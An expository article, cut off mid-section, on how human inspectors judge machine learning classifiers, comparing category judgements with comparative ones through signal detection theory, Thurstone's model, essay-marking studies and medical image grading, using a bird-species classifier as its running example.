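# Comparing cases or sorting them into categories: how people inspect machine learning classifiers

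## The two ways of judging a case, and what an inspector needs to find out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. One classifier might sort heartbeats into normal and irregular, and another might sort photographs by what they show. In machine learning, developers supply many examples labeled with the correct class, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting rule, which nobody wrote by hand, can work very well, but people cannot simply read it off the numbers. To learn what the rule is and where it goes wrong, they have to look at cases. A case is a single input, such as an image, a text or a patient record.

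An inspector makes a category judgement when she takes a case on its own and asks whether the model's label for it is right. She makes a comparative judgement when she sets cases against each other and asks which is more like the class, or which two are most alike. It is hard to say whether comparison makes people more accurate, mainly because "comparative" can describe what is on the screen or the answer the person has to give, and one can be comparative without the other.

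### A model that names birds

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses several models that name the species of bird in a photograph. All were trained on CUB-200, a standard collection of photographs of 200 species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. Each model gives a photograph 200 scores, one per species, which add up to 1. The species with the highest score is the top label, and that score is the model's confidence.

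Suppose the photograph shows an Elegant Tern, a seabird with a black cap and a slim orange bill. The model gives 0.62 to Caspian Tern, 0.31 to Elegant Tern and the remaining 0.07 to the other 198 species. Its top label, Caspian Tern, is wrong. Elegant Tern is a rival category, a class that the model ranks just below its chosen label. A confidence of 0.62 does not guarantee that a label is correct, and labels with much higher confidence can also be wrong. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) collected photographs that a classifier had mislabelled with a confidence of 0.8 or more, to serve as hard cases for people.

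If all possible photographs lay spread out like points on a map, the model's decision boundary would be the line where its top label changes from one species to another. The same map has a second line, where the true species changes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, write the true labelling as a function $f$ and the model's labelling as a function $g$, and define model error for a case $x$ as

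$$z(x) = \mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq g(x)],$$

which is 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. All the errors lie between the two lines. So there are three things an inspector might want to know about the tern: what bird it is, what the model will call it, and whether those agree. With only two classes, someone who knows the model's label and knows that it is wrong also knows the true one. With 200 species, rejecting "Caspian Tern" leaves 199 candidates.

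On the way from photograph to scores, the model computes a list of numbers called an embedding. For a bird model built on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the list that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues use has 2,048 entries. No developer assigned a meaning to any entry; they are whatever training left behind as useful for telling species apart. Close lists mean photographs that the model treats as similar, and the usual measure of closeness is ordinary straight-line distance,

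$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(e_i(x) - e_i(x')\big)^2},$$

where $e_i(x)$ is entry $i$ of the embedding of $x$. To find the nearest neighbour of the tern, software computes the embedding of every stored photograph and returns the one at the smallest distance. A birdwatcher might not agree that the two are alike. They could have landed close together because both show the same grey sea.

### Three reasons to inspect, and what success means in each

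One reason to inspect a classifier is to understand what it responds to. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) define this in a way that can be tested: a person understands a model if she can predict its output on new inputs, whether or not that output is correct. One of their examples is a model that separates huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and ignores the animal. Someone who understands this model will correctly predict that it mislabels an animal shown against the other animal's usual background. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) applies the same test outside image classification, to algorithms that rank social media feeds.

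If the bird model is usually right, a good birdwatcher can predict most of its outputs by naming the bird, even if she knows nothing about the model. The test design in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) prevents this by balancing cases that the model gets right against cases that it gets wrong.

A developer who is debugging cares about the errors themselves and wants to move the model's decision boundary to eliminate them. She has to spot wrong labels and then find what they have in common. An inspector who rejects "Caspian Tern" has spotted a wrong label, but she still has to notice, for example, that the model confuses terns whose bills are in shadow. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen describe telling right outputs from wrong ones as model debugging, but it is only the first of these two steps.

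Spotting also takes some knowledge of birds. Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations of a model derive from the model's own decision boundary, so a person can learn about $g$ from them, but cannot learn about $f$ or the errors from them alone. For that she needs some prior sense of what matters in the task, for example that bill shape, not water colour, separates terns.

The third job is auditing, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. The auditor of a classifier wants to know whether its decision boundary and errors conform to those standards, such as a law against unequal treatment or a limit on dangerous mistakes. Suppose a conservation agency pays volunteers for each sighting that the bird model confirms, and the model fails more often on photographs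 from cheap phones. No single photograph can reveal that pattern. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists a relevant condition for aerospace audits, which is that the evidence must be at the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system needs a test of the whole system. The condition was written with aircraft and integrated software in mind, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the bird model, where a fault that affects a group of photographs needs evidence about groups.

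An audit therefore succeeds when it produces a finding that somebody else can check. An inspector's private conviction that the model is fine is not enough, even if it is well founded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of the leading AI companies, calls for independent auditors and for reports that state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. An ornithologist might catch every wrong label without knowing why the model produced it. Someone who has worked out that the model labels any white bird over water a tern could predict its outputs without being able to recognise a tern. An interface that helps with one task may not help with another.

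### The screen and the answer

The display is what the person sees, either one case alone or several side by side. The response is what she must do, either assign a category or compare. Either display can go with either response, which gives four combinations.

| | Response: assign a category | Response: compare cases |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph on the screen at a time | The tern appears alone. "Is this a Caspian Tern?" | Two photographs appear one after the other. "Which was more like a Caspian Tern?" |
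| Several photographs side by side | The tern appears next to training photographs of Caspian Terns. "Is the label right?" | Two photographs appear together. "Which is more like a Caspian Tern?" |

The display determines what information an inspector can see and how much she must remember, while the type of response determines what she does with that information. To assign a category, she needs a criterion, an internal cut-off for how much a bird must resemble a Caspian Tern before she says yes. Two inspectors can see the same difference between two bills and still answer differently because one has a stricter cut-off. A comparative response needs no such cut-off, since she can say that the left bird is more like a Caspian Tern even if neither bird is one. However, her answer alone doesn't establish whether either label is right, which is often what the developer wanted to know.

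Showing several photographs but asking for a category response causes the most confusion, because most research on explaining classifiers with examples does this. In the accept/reject task, a person sees a case and the model's label and says whether the label is right. In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's version, the person first saw a short dictionary definition of the predicted class and three sample photographs of it. She then saw the input, the top label and the confidence, and in one condition also the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. In that condition she had six reference photographs for a single Yes or No question. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also included reference photographs from rival categories (contrastive examples), and the answer was again Yes or No.

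This is a category judgement, even if the screen shows many comparisons. The person very likely does compare the birds before answering, but she still has to decide how similar they must be for her to say yes, and she could say yes to every case.

The literature uses the term "distinction task" for two different tasks. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues use it for the accept/reject task. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, use it for a forced choice, a task in which the person must pick one of the options shown, in this case the correct prediction out of four for the same image. Blind guessing scores 50% on a balanced accept/reject test and 25% on the four-way choice, so a percentage from a "distinction task" is hard to interpret without knowing which task was used.

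### What an inspector can put next to a case

With the tern on the screen, the inspector has several kinds of comparison to choose from.

- She can look at similar cases, normally the nearest neighbours in the embedding. A heartbeat tool in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) retrieves the 50 recorded beats closest to the one in question and lets a physician lay their traces over each other. If the neighbours agree, the plot looks almost like a single line, and if they don't it looks like noise.
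- She can look at cases from rival categories: the nearest Elegant Tern beside the nearest Caspian Tern.
- She can compare the photograph with an altered copy of itself. She slims the bill or swaps the sea for grass, and sees whether the label changes. Such a copy is a counterfactual, an altered version of a case that shows how the model's output would change. In the heartbeat tool a physician can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen a beat, or just a part of it.
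- She can compare one group of cases with another, such as phone photographs with photographs from proper cameras.
- She can compare one model with another on the same photographs. *Boxer* (2020) describes software for this which treats each classifier as a sealed box and works only with its outputs. A user can select the cases that one model gets wrong, select those that another gets wrong, and intersect the two sets to see what defeats both.

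When an inspector examines a group of cases or a whole model rather than a single label, much of the evidence consists of counts. The inspector has to judge which groups to count and how large a difference must be to matter.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. Rejecting a correct output is underreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior and distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind. An inspector may distrust the bird model and still press Yes because she has 400 photographs to get through before lunch.

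Researchers define overreliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In most of them, the person answers alone, then sees the model's answer and may revise her own. The traditional definition counts any final acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance, even if the inspector had already mistaken the bird for a Caspian Tern before she saw the model give the same label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where her first answer was correct and she switched to the model's wrong one. An accept/reject task that shows the label from the start records no first answer, so only the traditional definition can be applied to it.

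Even on the broad definition, overall accuracy can hide overreliance completely. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ the share of right outputs that the inspector accepts, and $r$ the share of wrong outputs that she rejects. Her accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

Her rate of overreliance is $1-r$, and her rate of underreliance is $1-a$. One hypothetical inspector accepts everything, so $a=1$ and $r=0$. Another accepts 85% of right outputs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The best bird model in *PCNN* is right on 88.59% of its test photographs. On that natural mix of right and wrong outputs, the first inspector scores 88.6% without looking at any photographs, while the second scores 84.4%.

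For the test of people in *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 photographs that the model got right and 300 that it got wrong. On that mix, the first inspector would drop to 50% and the second would score 82.5%. The image sets of Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen held 150 right outputs and 300 wrong ones, half of the wrong ones caused by deliberate tampering with the image. On those sets, the first inspector would score about 33%. The inspectors' order has reversed only because the mix of right and wrong outputs changed.

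Counting how often people agree with the model has the same defect, as Raees and Papangelis point out, since agreement is good or bad depending on whether the model was right. An easy remedy is to report $a$ and $r$ separately, which matters when judging comparative displays. If a screen full of similar birds makes an inspector more doubtful, she will reject more wrong labels, and overreliance will fall, but she will also reject more right ones. On a test with many wrong outputs, her overall accuracy can rise even though she has only become stricter about accepting labels. A rise in $r$ is clear evidence that she sees the birds better only if $a$ has not fallen.

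## Are comparative judgements more accurate than category judgements?

The best theoretical reason to expect comparison to be more accurate is that it needs no criterion, which can be misplaced or shift between photographs. Psychologists have had a model of this for almost a century. People who favour comparison often cite the model, though it supports their case less than they tend to assume.

### Thurstone's model

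In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare two things. Each thing produces an impression somewhere on an internal scale. The impression is noisy, so the same tern looks slightly more or less like a Caspian Tern from one look to the next. The person picks the bird that gives the stronger impression. Usually that bird is more like a Caspian Tern, but sometimes the noise reverses the order.

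Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average impressions that photographs A and B produce, and let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be their standard deviations, which measure how widely the impressions scatter. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the probability that she picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. A positive $\rho$ helps her, because an error that shifts both impressions by the same amount cancels out. Researchers mostly use Thurstone's simplest version, Case 5, in which all impressions scatter equally and their errors are unrelated. The denominator is then $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If A's average lies one standard deviation above B's, she picks A 76% of the time,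 and if it lies two above, 92%.

The model also works in reverse. If people pick A over B 76% of the time, A probably lies about one standard deviation higher. Enough pairs will place a whole collection on one scale, although nobody ever gave any item a number. Modern work often replaces the bell curve with a very similar formula that is easier to compute, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}},$$

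where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the scores of the two items.

### One judge, two questions

Signal detection theory applies the same idea of noisy impressions to yes/no answers. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to describe how people notice faint signals. Suppose half the photographs show Elegant Terns and half show Caspian Terns. On the judge's internal scale of likeness to a Caspian Tern, the Elegant Terns average 0 and the Caspian Terns average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Her sensitivity, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here $d' = 1$, so her impressions of the two groups overlap a lot.

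In the yes/no task she sees one photograph and says yes if her impression exceeds her criterion. The best criterion is halfway, at 0.5, which makes her right with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, whichever species she sees. In a two-option forced choice she sees one photograph of each species and picks the bird that looks more like a Caspian Tern, and she is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%.

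A badly placed criterion lowers her accuracy slightly. If it sits at 1 instead of 0.5, she accepts only 50% of the Caspian Terns and rejects 84% of the Elegant ones, which averages 67%. A criterion that varies can lower her accuracy more. Suppose its average position is 0.5, but it varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 1. Her answer depends on the difference between her impression and the criterion. Both now vary, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to $\sqrt{2}$, and her accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 64%. Her accuracy in the forced choice stays at 76% in both cases, because that task doesn't use a criterion.

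### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Perception is equally sharp in both tasks, since $d'$ is 1 in each. The forced-choice judge scores higher, at 76%, because she has a second photograph and knows that exactly one of the two shows a Caspian Tern. Any sign that the left bird isn't a Caspian Tern is therefore evidence that the right one is.

A yes/no judge who gets two separate photographs of the same bird improves by just as much. If she adds her two impressions, the species averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. A criterion halfway between the averages then gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, again 76%. Someone inspecting a classifier is seldom guaranteed a pair with one bird of each species. If she looks at two photographs that the model has labelled Caspian Tern, both labels may be right, or both wrong.

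A yes/no answer also loses information. Suppose the judge scores each photograph separately from 0 to 100, and software then picks the higher-scoring photograph in a pair. If she uses the scale consistently, the software is right 76% of the time, as often as she would have been comparing the photographs side by side. If she can only answer yes or no, and the software picks at random when her two answers match, it is right 69% of the time.

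Side-by-side comparison is more accurate when her use of the scale shifts between photographs. If it shifts independently each time, with a standard deviation of 1, the software's success rate falls to $\Phi(1/2)$, or 69%, while direct comparison stays at 76%. A constant habit of scoring high or low doesn't affect the software's success rate, because it cancels out when the software compares two of her scores.

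So a lot depends on how unstable people's internal scales are, and on whether something that takes less effort than a second photograph, such as a written standard, can steady them. The model also treats $d'$ as fixed. A second photograph might raise it if it draws her attention to the bills, or if she learns over many pairs how the species differ, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

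### Why a judge's scale moves

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard one tone at a time and had to identify it. When the tones differed only in pitch, people could identify about six before they began to confuse them, although they can distinguish far more when two tones play one after the other. This limit applies to things that vary in a single respect. Birdwatchers can name hundreds of species on sight because birds differ in many ways. But a question of degree, such as how much a doubtful tern resembles a Caspian Tern, seems more like identifying a tone by its pitch.

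The psychologist Donald Laming went further and denied that absolute judgement exists, arguing that people always compare, if only with something they remember. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that people who quote this usually omit his further claim that such judgements are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing things than at judging them singly, but not good at either.

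If a remembered case stands in for the missing second photograph, then a category judgement should depend on what the judge has recently seen. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, gives this a formula. The judgement $J$ of a case is a weighted average,

$$J = wR + (1-w)F,$$

where $R$ is the case's position between the lowest and highest cases in the set, $F$ is the share of cases in the set that lie below it, and $w$ comes out near one half in experiments.

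Suppose two batches of photographs each run from 0 to 100 in likeness to a Caspian Tern, and the same photograph scores 40 in both, so that $R = 0.4$. If the first batch has mostly poor likenesses, 80% of its photographs might score below 40, which gives $F = 0.8$ and $J = 0.6$. If the second has mostly good likenesses, only 10% might score below 40, which gives $F = 0.1$ and $J = 0.25$. An inspector who says yes above 0.5 will accept the photograph in the first batch and reject it in the second, although its order relative to any other photograph is the same in both. An inspector who starts with the model's most confident labels may therefore apply a different standard from a colleague who starts with the doubtful ones, even if they are equally good at seeing likeness.

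### Ratings of people and marks for essays

Goffin and Olson make the broadest claim for comparison in *Is It All Relative?*, a review of research on how people rate themselves and others, for example in assessments of job performance. Absolute ratings use scales that mention nobody else, while comparative ratings ask where a person stands relative to other people. Where researchers had compared the two, Goffin and Olson found evidence that comparative ratings were more valid, although the fields they reviewed rely almost entirely on absolute ones. This kind of comparative rating changes the response raters give without necessarily showing them anything more. They may be comparing an employee with others from memory, so the gain, if it is real, need not come from having two cases in view.

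The most direct tests come from school examinations. In comparative marking, examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, then turns thousands of these choices into a score for each essay. Because examiners don't give marks, they can't be too generous or too harsh. The scores tend to be reliable, meaning a large share of their variation reflects real differences between essays rather than error. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 such exercises in which reliability ranged from .73 to .99, higher than is typical when examiners mark essays against a scoring guide.

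However, each essay in such an exercise is compared a dozen or more times, while an ordinary examination essay usually gets one mark from one person. Pooling alone could explain much of the difference. With $d' = 1$, three independent yes/no judges who vote on each photograph are right 77% of the time, slightly more often than one forced-choice judge.

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher separated the effect of pooling judgements from the effect of comparing essays. They used 150 English essays that one group of examiners had compared in random pairs and that 17 other examiners had each marked in the ordinary way. For every real comparison, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. This gave them a second data set with the same pairs and the same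 number of judgements, but derived from marks instead of direct comparisons. They fitted the same kind of model to both sets and checked how well the scores matched the pupils' results in a separate piece of English coursework and in English literature.

| How the essays got their scores | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
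| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | .57 | .61 |
| Imitation comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | .56 | .65 |
| One marker | 1 | 7 | .48 | .54 |
| One marker, adjusted for harshness and spread | 1 | 7 | .51 | .58 |
| Two markers, adjusted | 2 | 14 | .58 | .65 |
| Average of all 17 markers | 17 | 119 | .66 | .74 |

The real comparisons did better than a single marker, but the imitation ones did about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit comes from the number of judgements and the way the model combines them, and that putting two essays side by side does not in itself improve judgement. Each comparison was quick, taking 3.5 minutes to cover two essays, while marking one essay took about 7 minutes by the markers' own estimates. But in total the real comparisons took more time than three rounds of marking would have, and they predicted the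 pupils' other results only about as well as two rounds.

A more direct test looks at single decisions instead of pooling them. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, used 20 data sets from examinations in geography, sociology, English and mathematics. For each pair of scripts, he recorded which one an examiner had preferred and which one had the higher original mark. He then checked whether the examiners' choices or the marks agreed better with the candidates' results on their other papers. The marks agreed better in 16 of the 20 sets. In one typical set of 517 comparisons, the correlation with the difference in the candidates' other results was .57 for the examiners' choices and .66 for the choices implied by the marks. The 20 sets are not fully independent, since ten come from the same English language qualification and three of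 the four exceptions come from one geography paper.

This result is surprising if people are better at comparing. Gill notes that an earlier experiment found the opposite, with examiners judging scripts more accurately against each other than against a grade. Those examiners had no mark scheme (a written list of what earns credit) and had to rely on their own idea of what each grade looks like. Ordinary markers do have one. The obvious explanation is that a written standard keeps judgements consistent, so judges gain little from comparing. An inspector with a good field guide to consult may be in much the same position as those markers.

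Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested what different marking methods achieve in a fixed amount of examiners' time. They used three matched sets of 150 essays. Fifteen examiners compared the essays in one set in pairs and ranked those in another in packs of ten. Ten of the examiners also graded the third set by a simplified method called "levels only", in which a marker picks one of a few broad levels for content and another for technical accuracy, without fine-tuning the mark inside a level. This is a pure but coarse category judgement. The study judged each method against pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam paper.

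| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | .60 to .64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | .63 | .62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | .84 | .71 |
| Packs of ten in order | 3 | 153 | .80 | .58 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | .38 | .61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | .75 | .71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | .87 | .74 |

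Three quick category judgements matched ten comparisons and took about half the time. The three methods used different essays, the essays that went into packs were harder to predict from the start, and the differences in correlation were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't prove that grading is more accurate than comparing. But it also gives no evidence that comparing gets information from examiners that grading cannot.

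In all three studies, the measure of accuracy was itself made of marks, which may have favoured marking. Walland and Benton report a follow-up in which examiners scored the other essay by comparison instead, and the paired scores predicted it no better or worse. It may also matter that all three studies come from the research division of one examination organisation, where ordinary marking is the established method.

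### Replies, and what a reliability figure can hide

Advocates of comparison have answered parts of this objection. Jones, in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published comparative studies using raw scores instead of the statistical model, and found that reliability and validity suffered in only about a fifth of cases. This weakens the idea that good results depend on the model. It does not answer the larger part of the objection, because his raw scores still pool many judgements per item.

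Kelly and colleagues argue that advocates of comparison haven't shown why it should work, though they don't claim that it fails. Researchers say psychology has proved that people are better at comparing, but cite little beyond Thurstone and Laming. Thurstone asked people about short statements and handwriting samples, which they could take in almost at once, and he doubted that the method suited very mixed material. With essays of several pages, a judge has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the internal standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. When Thurstone's assumptions don't fit, some advocates reply that the psychology doesn't matter because the method works in practice, which is hard to reconcile with citing psychology as the reason to use it.

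This criticism probably applies less to photographs. Photographs of two terns fit on one screen, and a person can look back and forth between the bills in a second, which is much closer to what Thurstone had in mind. So the essay results can't establish that comparison is useless for images, but they do show that high reliability alone isn't evidence that a comparative method leads to better judgement.

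Reliability can also be misleadingly high. In adaptive comparative marking, software pairs essays with similar scores so far, to save effort. For the 150 essays in Benton and Gallacher, adaptive pairing gave a reliability of .97 and random pairing only .72. Yet the adaptive scores predicted the pupils' other results less well (.51 and .58, against .57 and .61 for random pairing). A likely explanation is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck gets a high score and then mostly meets other high scorers, so it seldom faces the middling essays that would have lowered its score. The scores end up more spread out than the essays' real quality, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences.

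In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyse 101 comparative data sets from several disciplines. They conclude that the same statistic can stand in for agreement between separate groups of judges, but they recommend a more cautious threshold of .8 instead of the customary .7. They also find that about ten comparisons per item are usually enough.

Even an accurate reliability figure shows only that judges would produce the same order again, not that the order reflects the right quality. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which pupils and teachers each compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Both groups were consistent, with reliabilities of .89 and .87, but the pupils rewarded recall of facts and the teachers rewarded scientific explanation. Pooling judgements removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors the judges share.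 If ten inspectors all took a grey sea for a sign of a Caspian Tern, their ranking would be very reliable but inaccurate.

Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never took the validity of comparison for granted and have spent years testing it. In one line of that work, research mathematicians and postgraduates who had given up mathematics at 16 compared the same material. The non-mathematicians' judgements were unreliable, and their scores matched the mathematicians' only modestly. This is reassuring, because comparisons by people who don't know the subject should come out badly. It also means that an inspector who compares cases still needs to know about birds.

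Similar limits appear when people compare arguments. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 written justifications from teams that had worked on reasoning problems with known answers. They showed 218 untrained online workers pairs of justifications for the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one answer was more accurate, the workers picked its justification 62.2% of the time. Six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning, who judged a selection of the problems, did so 74.4% of the time. On the material that both groups judged, the workers did so 66% of the time and the experts 76%.

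Those averages cover a wide range. The untrained workers scored 98% on one visual pattern puzzle but 36%, well below chance, on one critical reasoning exercise. When they compared justifications, the share of comparisons a justification won correlated .34 with accuracy. Its word count correlated .27, so always picking the longer justification would have come fairly close to the workers' performance.

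Both groups judged only pairs of cases, so the results of Marcoci and colleagues can't show that comparing pairs is more accurate than rating single cases. Signal detection theory can help interpret an experiment that tests both. Under the simple model, a forced-choice score of 74.4% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.93, and an unbiased yes/no judge with that sensitivity would score 68%. An experiment that found 74% for pairs and 68% for single cases would therefore have found no difference in how well people judge.

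### Doctors who draw the line in different places

Judging medical images is closer to inspecting a classifier, and the main difficulty there seems to be the criterion itself. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of babies born early. In severe cases, the blood vessels at the back of the eye become abnormally wide and twisted. Doctors call this plus disease, and it counts directly towards the decision to treat with a laser or an injection into the eye. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* explains that *pre-plus* covers vessels that are abnormal, but not abnormal enough for plus. Pre-plus and plus mark points on a continuous range.

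Specialists often disagree about which babies have plus disease. *SmartPlus*, which describes software that scores the vessels on a continuous scale, attributes this mainly to experts using different cut-points between levels of abnormality. Suppose two doctors perceive the same severity in each of 100 images, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst 20 and the other in the worst 40. They disagree about 20 images. If they were instead asked which eye looked worse in every possible pair, they would agree on all 4,950 pairs.

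Real doctors also differ in how severe they perceive a case to be. *Plus Disease* attributes some of the disagreement to the examination, in which the doctor looks into the moving and sometimes poorly dilated eye of a premature baby. But if cut-points are the main problem, the same doctors should agree much better on the order of severity than on the diagnosis. A fair test would have them both label and compare the same images. It would also rank the images by the average of several doctors' labels, because the essay studies suggest that pooled grades can order things about as well as pooled comparisons.

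According to *Plus Disease*, doctors have traditionally made this diagnosis as a yes/no decision by comparing the baby's eye with reference images. They still disagreed, presumably because each doctor had to decide how close to the reference was close enough. Most tools that explain a classifier with examples have the same format, in which people see cases to compare but respond with a category.

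Another remedy is to use finer categories. In *Does field of view matter?*, experts sorted images into five grades, including three for plus disease. The paper reports that an earlier study by the same authors found that finer grades help clinicians tell levels of severity apart. That fits the signal detection account, which attributes much of what is lost in yes/no judgements to reducing a graded impression to one of two answers.

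### Two cases in order, both unacceptable

A doctor who knows that the left eye looks worse than the right still doesn't know whether to treat either. In the Bradley-Terry model this is a matter of algebra. Add the same amount $k$ to every score, and each probability stays as it was, because

$$(\theta_A + k) - (\theta_B + k) = \theta_A - \theta_B.$$

A set of excellent essays and a set of dreadful ones can therefore produce the same pattern of wins and losses. Adding more judges and pairs will make the ranking more precise but give no information about $k$.

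The usual way around this problem is to include cases that someone has already judged. *Comparing the simplified pairs method* describes how examination boards can carry a grade boundary over from one year to the next by having examiners compare scripts from two versions of a test, which puts both versions on one scale. A developer could do the same with terns by adding a few photographs that an ornithologist has already judged. An inspector who answers "Is this more like a Caspian Tern than the borderline photograph?" is then making a category judgement, but with the criterion on the screen instead of in the inspector's head. The criterion should be more stable that way, but someone has to choose the borderline photograph, and a different ornithologist might choose another. The same problem arises when developers use comparative labels as test data for a classifier.

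Comparisons also leave out the reasons for a judgement. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists a main disadvantage: the scores carry less diagnostic detail, and it is less clear how examiners reached them. Kelly and colleagues worry that a pupil who appeals against a result could learn only that other essays won more often. A developer who is debugging has a similar problem, since she needs to know what went wrong with a photograph as well as which of two is worse. For an auditor, the bigger obstacle is that comparisons don't show whether a classifier meets a standard. Ten experts could compare two bird classifiers on the same photographs and all agree that one is better, even though both mislabel far too many terns to be usable.

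## Learning what a category is from pairs of cases

Comparing two photographs might teach an inspector something she can use in later judgements, even if it doesn't much improve the current one. She has to learn the model's own "Caspian Tern" category, mistakes included, from examples, much as a child learns what counts as a dog.

### How two photographs line up

Gentner and Markman (1997) describe comparison as structural alignment. A person who compares two things matches the parts of one to the parts of the other, and these matches determine which similarities and differences stand out. Each part can have at most one counterpart. If a relation such as "the bill projects from the head" matches, the things it relates must match too. When several alignments satisfy these rules, people prefer the one that preserves the largest connected system of relations.

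Suppose the left photograph shows a Caspian Tern with a thick red bill, and the right one shows an Elegant Tern with a slim orange bill and a reddish buoy behind it. Both birds are on a beach. Gentner and Markman describe a computer model of alignment whose three stages correspond to the first three steps here. The other two steps are what the viewer gains from the alignment.

1. Each element pairs up with anything similar, even if the pairings conflict. The red bill on the left matches the bill on the right, but it also matches the buoy.
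2. Pairings that fit together form clusters. Both bills project from a head, so bill goes with bill and head with head. The buoy doesn't project from a head, so it stays out of this cluster.
3. The clusters merge into the largest consistent match, which here pairs the whole left bird with the whole right bird.
4. The viewer now notices differences between parts that correspond. One bill is thick and the other slim, which is an alignable difference. The buoy has no counterpart on the left, so it is a nonalignable difference, and she is less likely to notice it.
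5. What she knows about the left bird suggests guesses about the right one. If the left photograph has the caption "Caspian Tern", she may suppose that the right bird is one too.

Gentner and Markman point out that such guesses need to be checked separately. In this example, the guess is wrong even though it comes from a good alignment.

The theory predicts, oddly, that differences are easier to find between similar things. Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, gave 32 students a page of 40 word pairs, half of them similar (hotel and motel) and half dissimilar (magazine and kitten). The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. On average they wrote differences for 11.4 similar pairs and only 5.9 dissimilar ones, although almost anything true of a kitten distinguishes it from a magazine. Nearly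 all of the gap came from alignable differences (9.0 against 3.9). The gap persisted (18.4 against 13.8) when separate groups of students saw only similar or only dissimilar pairs, so similar pairs attracting more attention can't be the whole explanation.

This suggests putting the tern next to another tern rather than a sparrow, and choosing photographs in which the birds are easy to line up. *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories* (Smith and Gentner, 2014) cites an experiment in which people found an error in a skeleton faster when the correct skeleton beside it had the same orientation than when it was mirrored. Flipping one photograph so that both terns face left might help in the same way.

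Smith and Gentner's own experiment used only moderately similar pairs of examples of positive and negative feedback systems. People who aligned the two cases before listing differences noticed different kinds than people who didn't, and the kinds they noticed predicted how well they later classified new examples.

### Pairs from one class and pairs from two

Comparing two Caspian Terns shows a learner which features can vary within the species. If one has a solid black cap and the other a streaky winter one, a solid cap can't be a requirement. Comparing a Caspian Tern with an Elegant Tern shows what separates the two species, and features they share, such as a white breast, don't help tell them apart. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* describes the same logic in young children's word learning, where an adult says either "this is a dax and this is also a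 dax" or "this one is a dax but this one is not".

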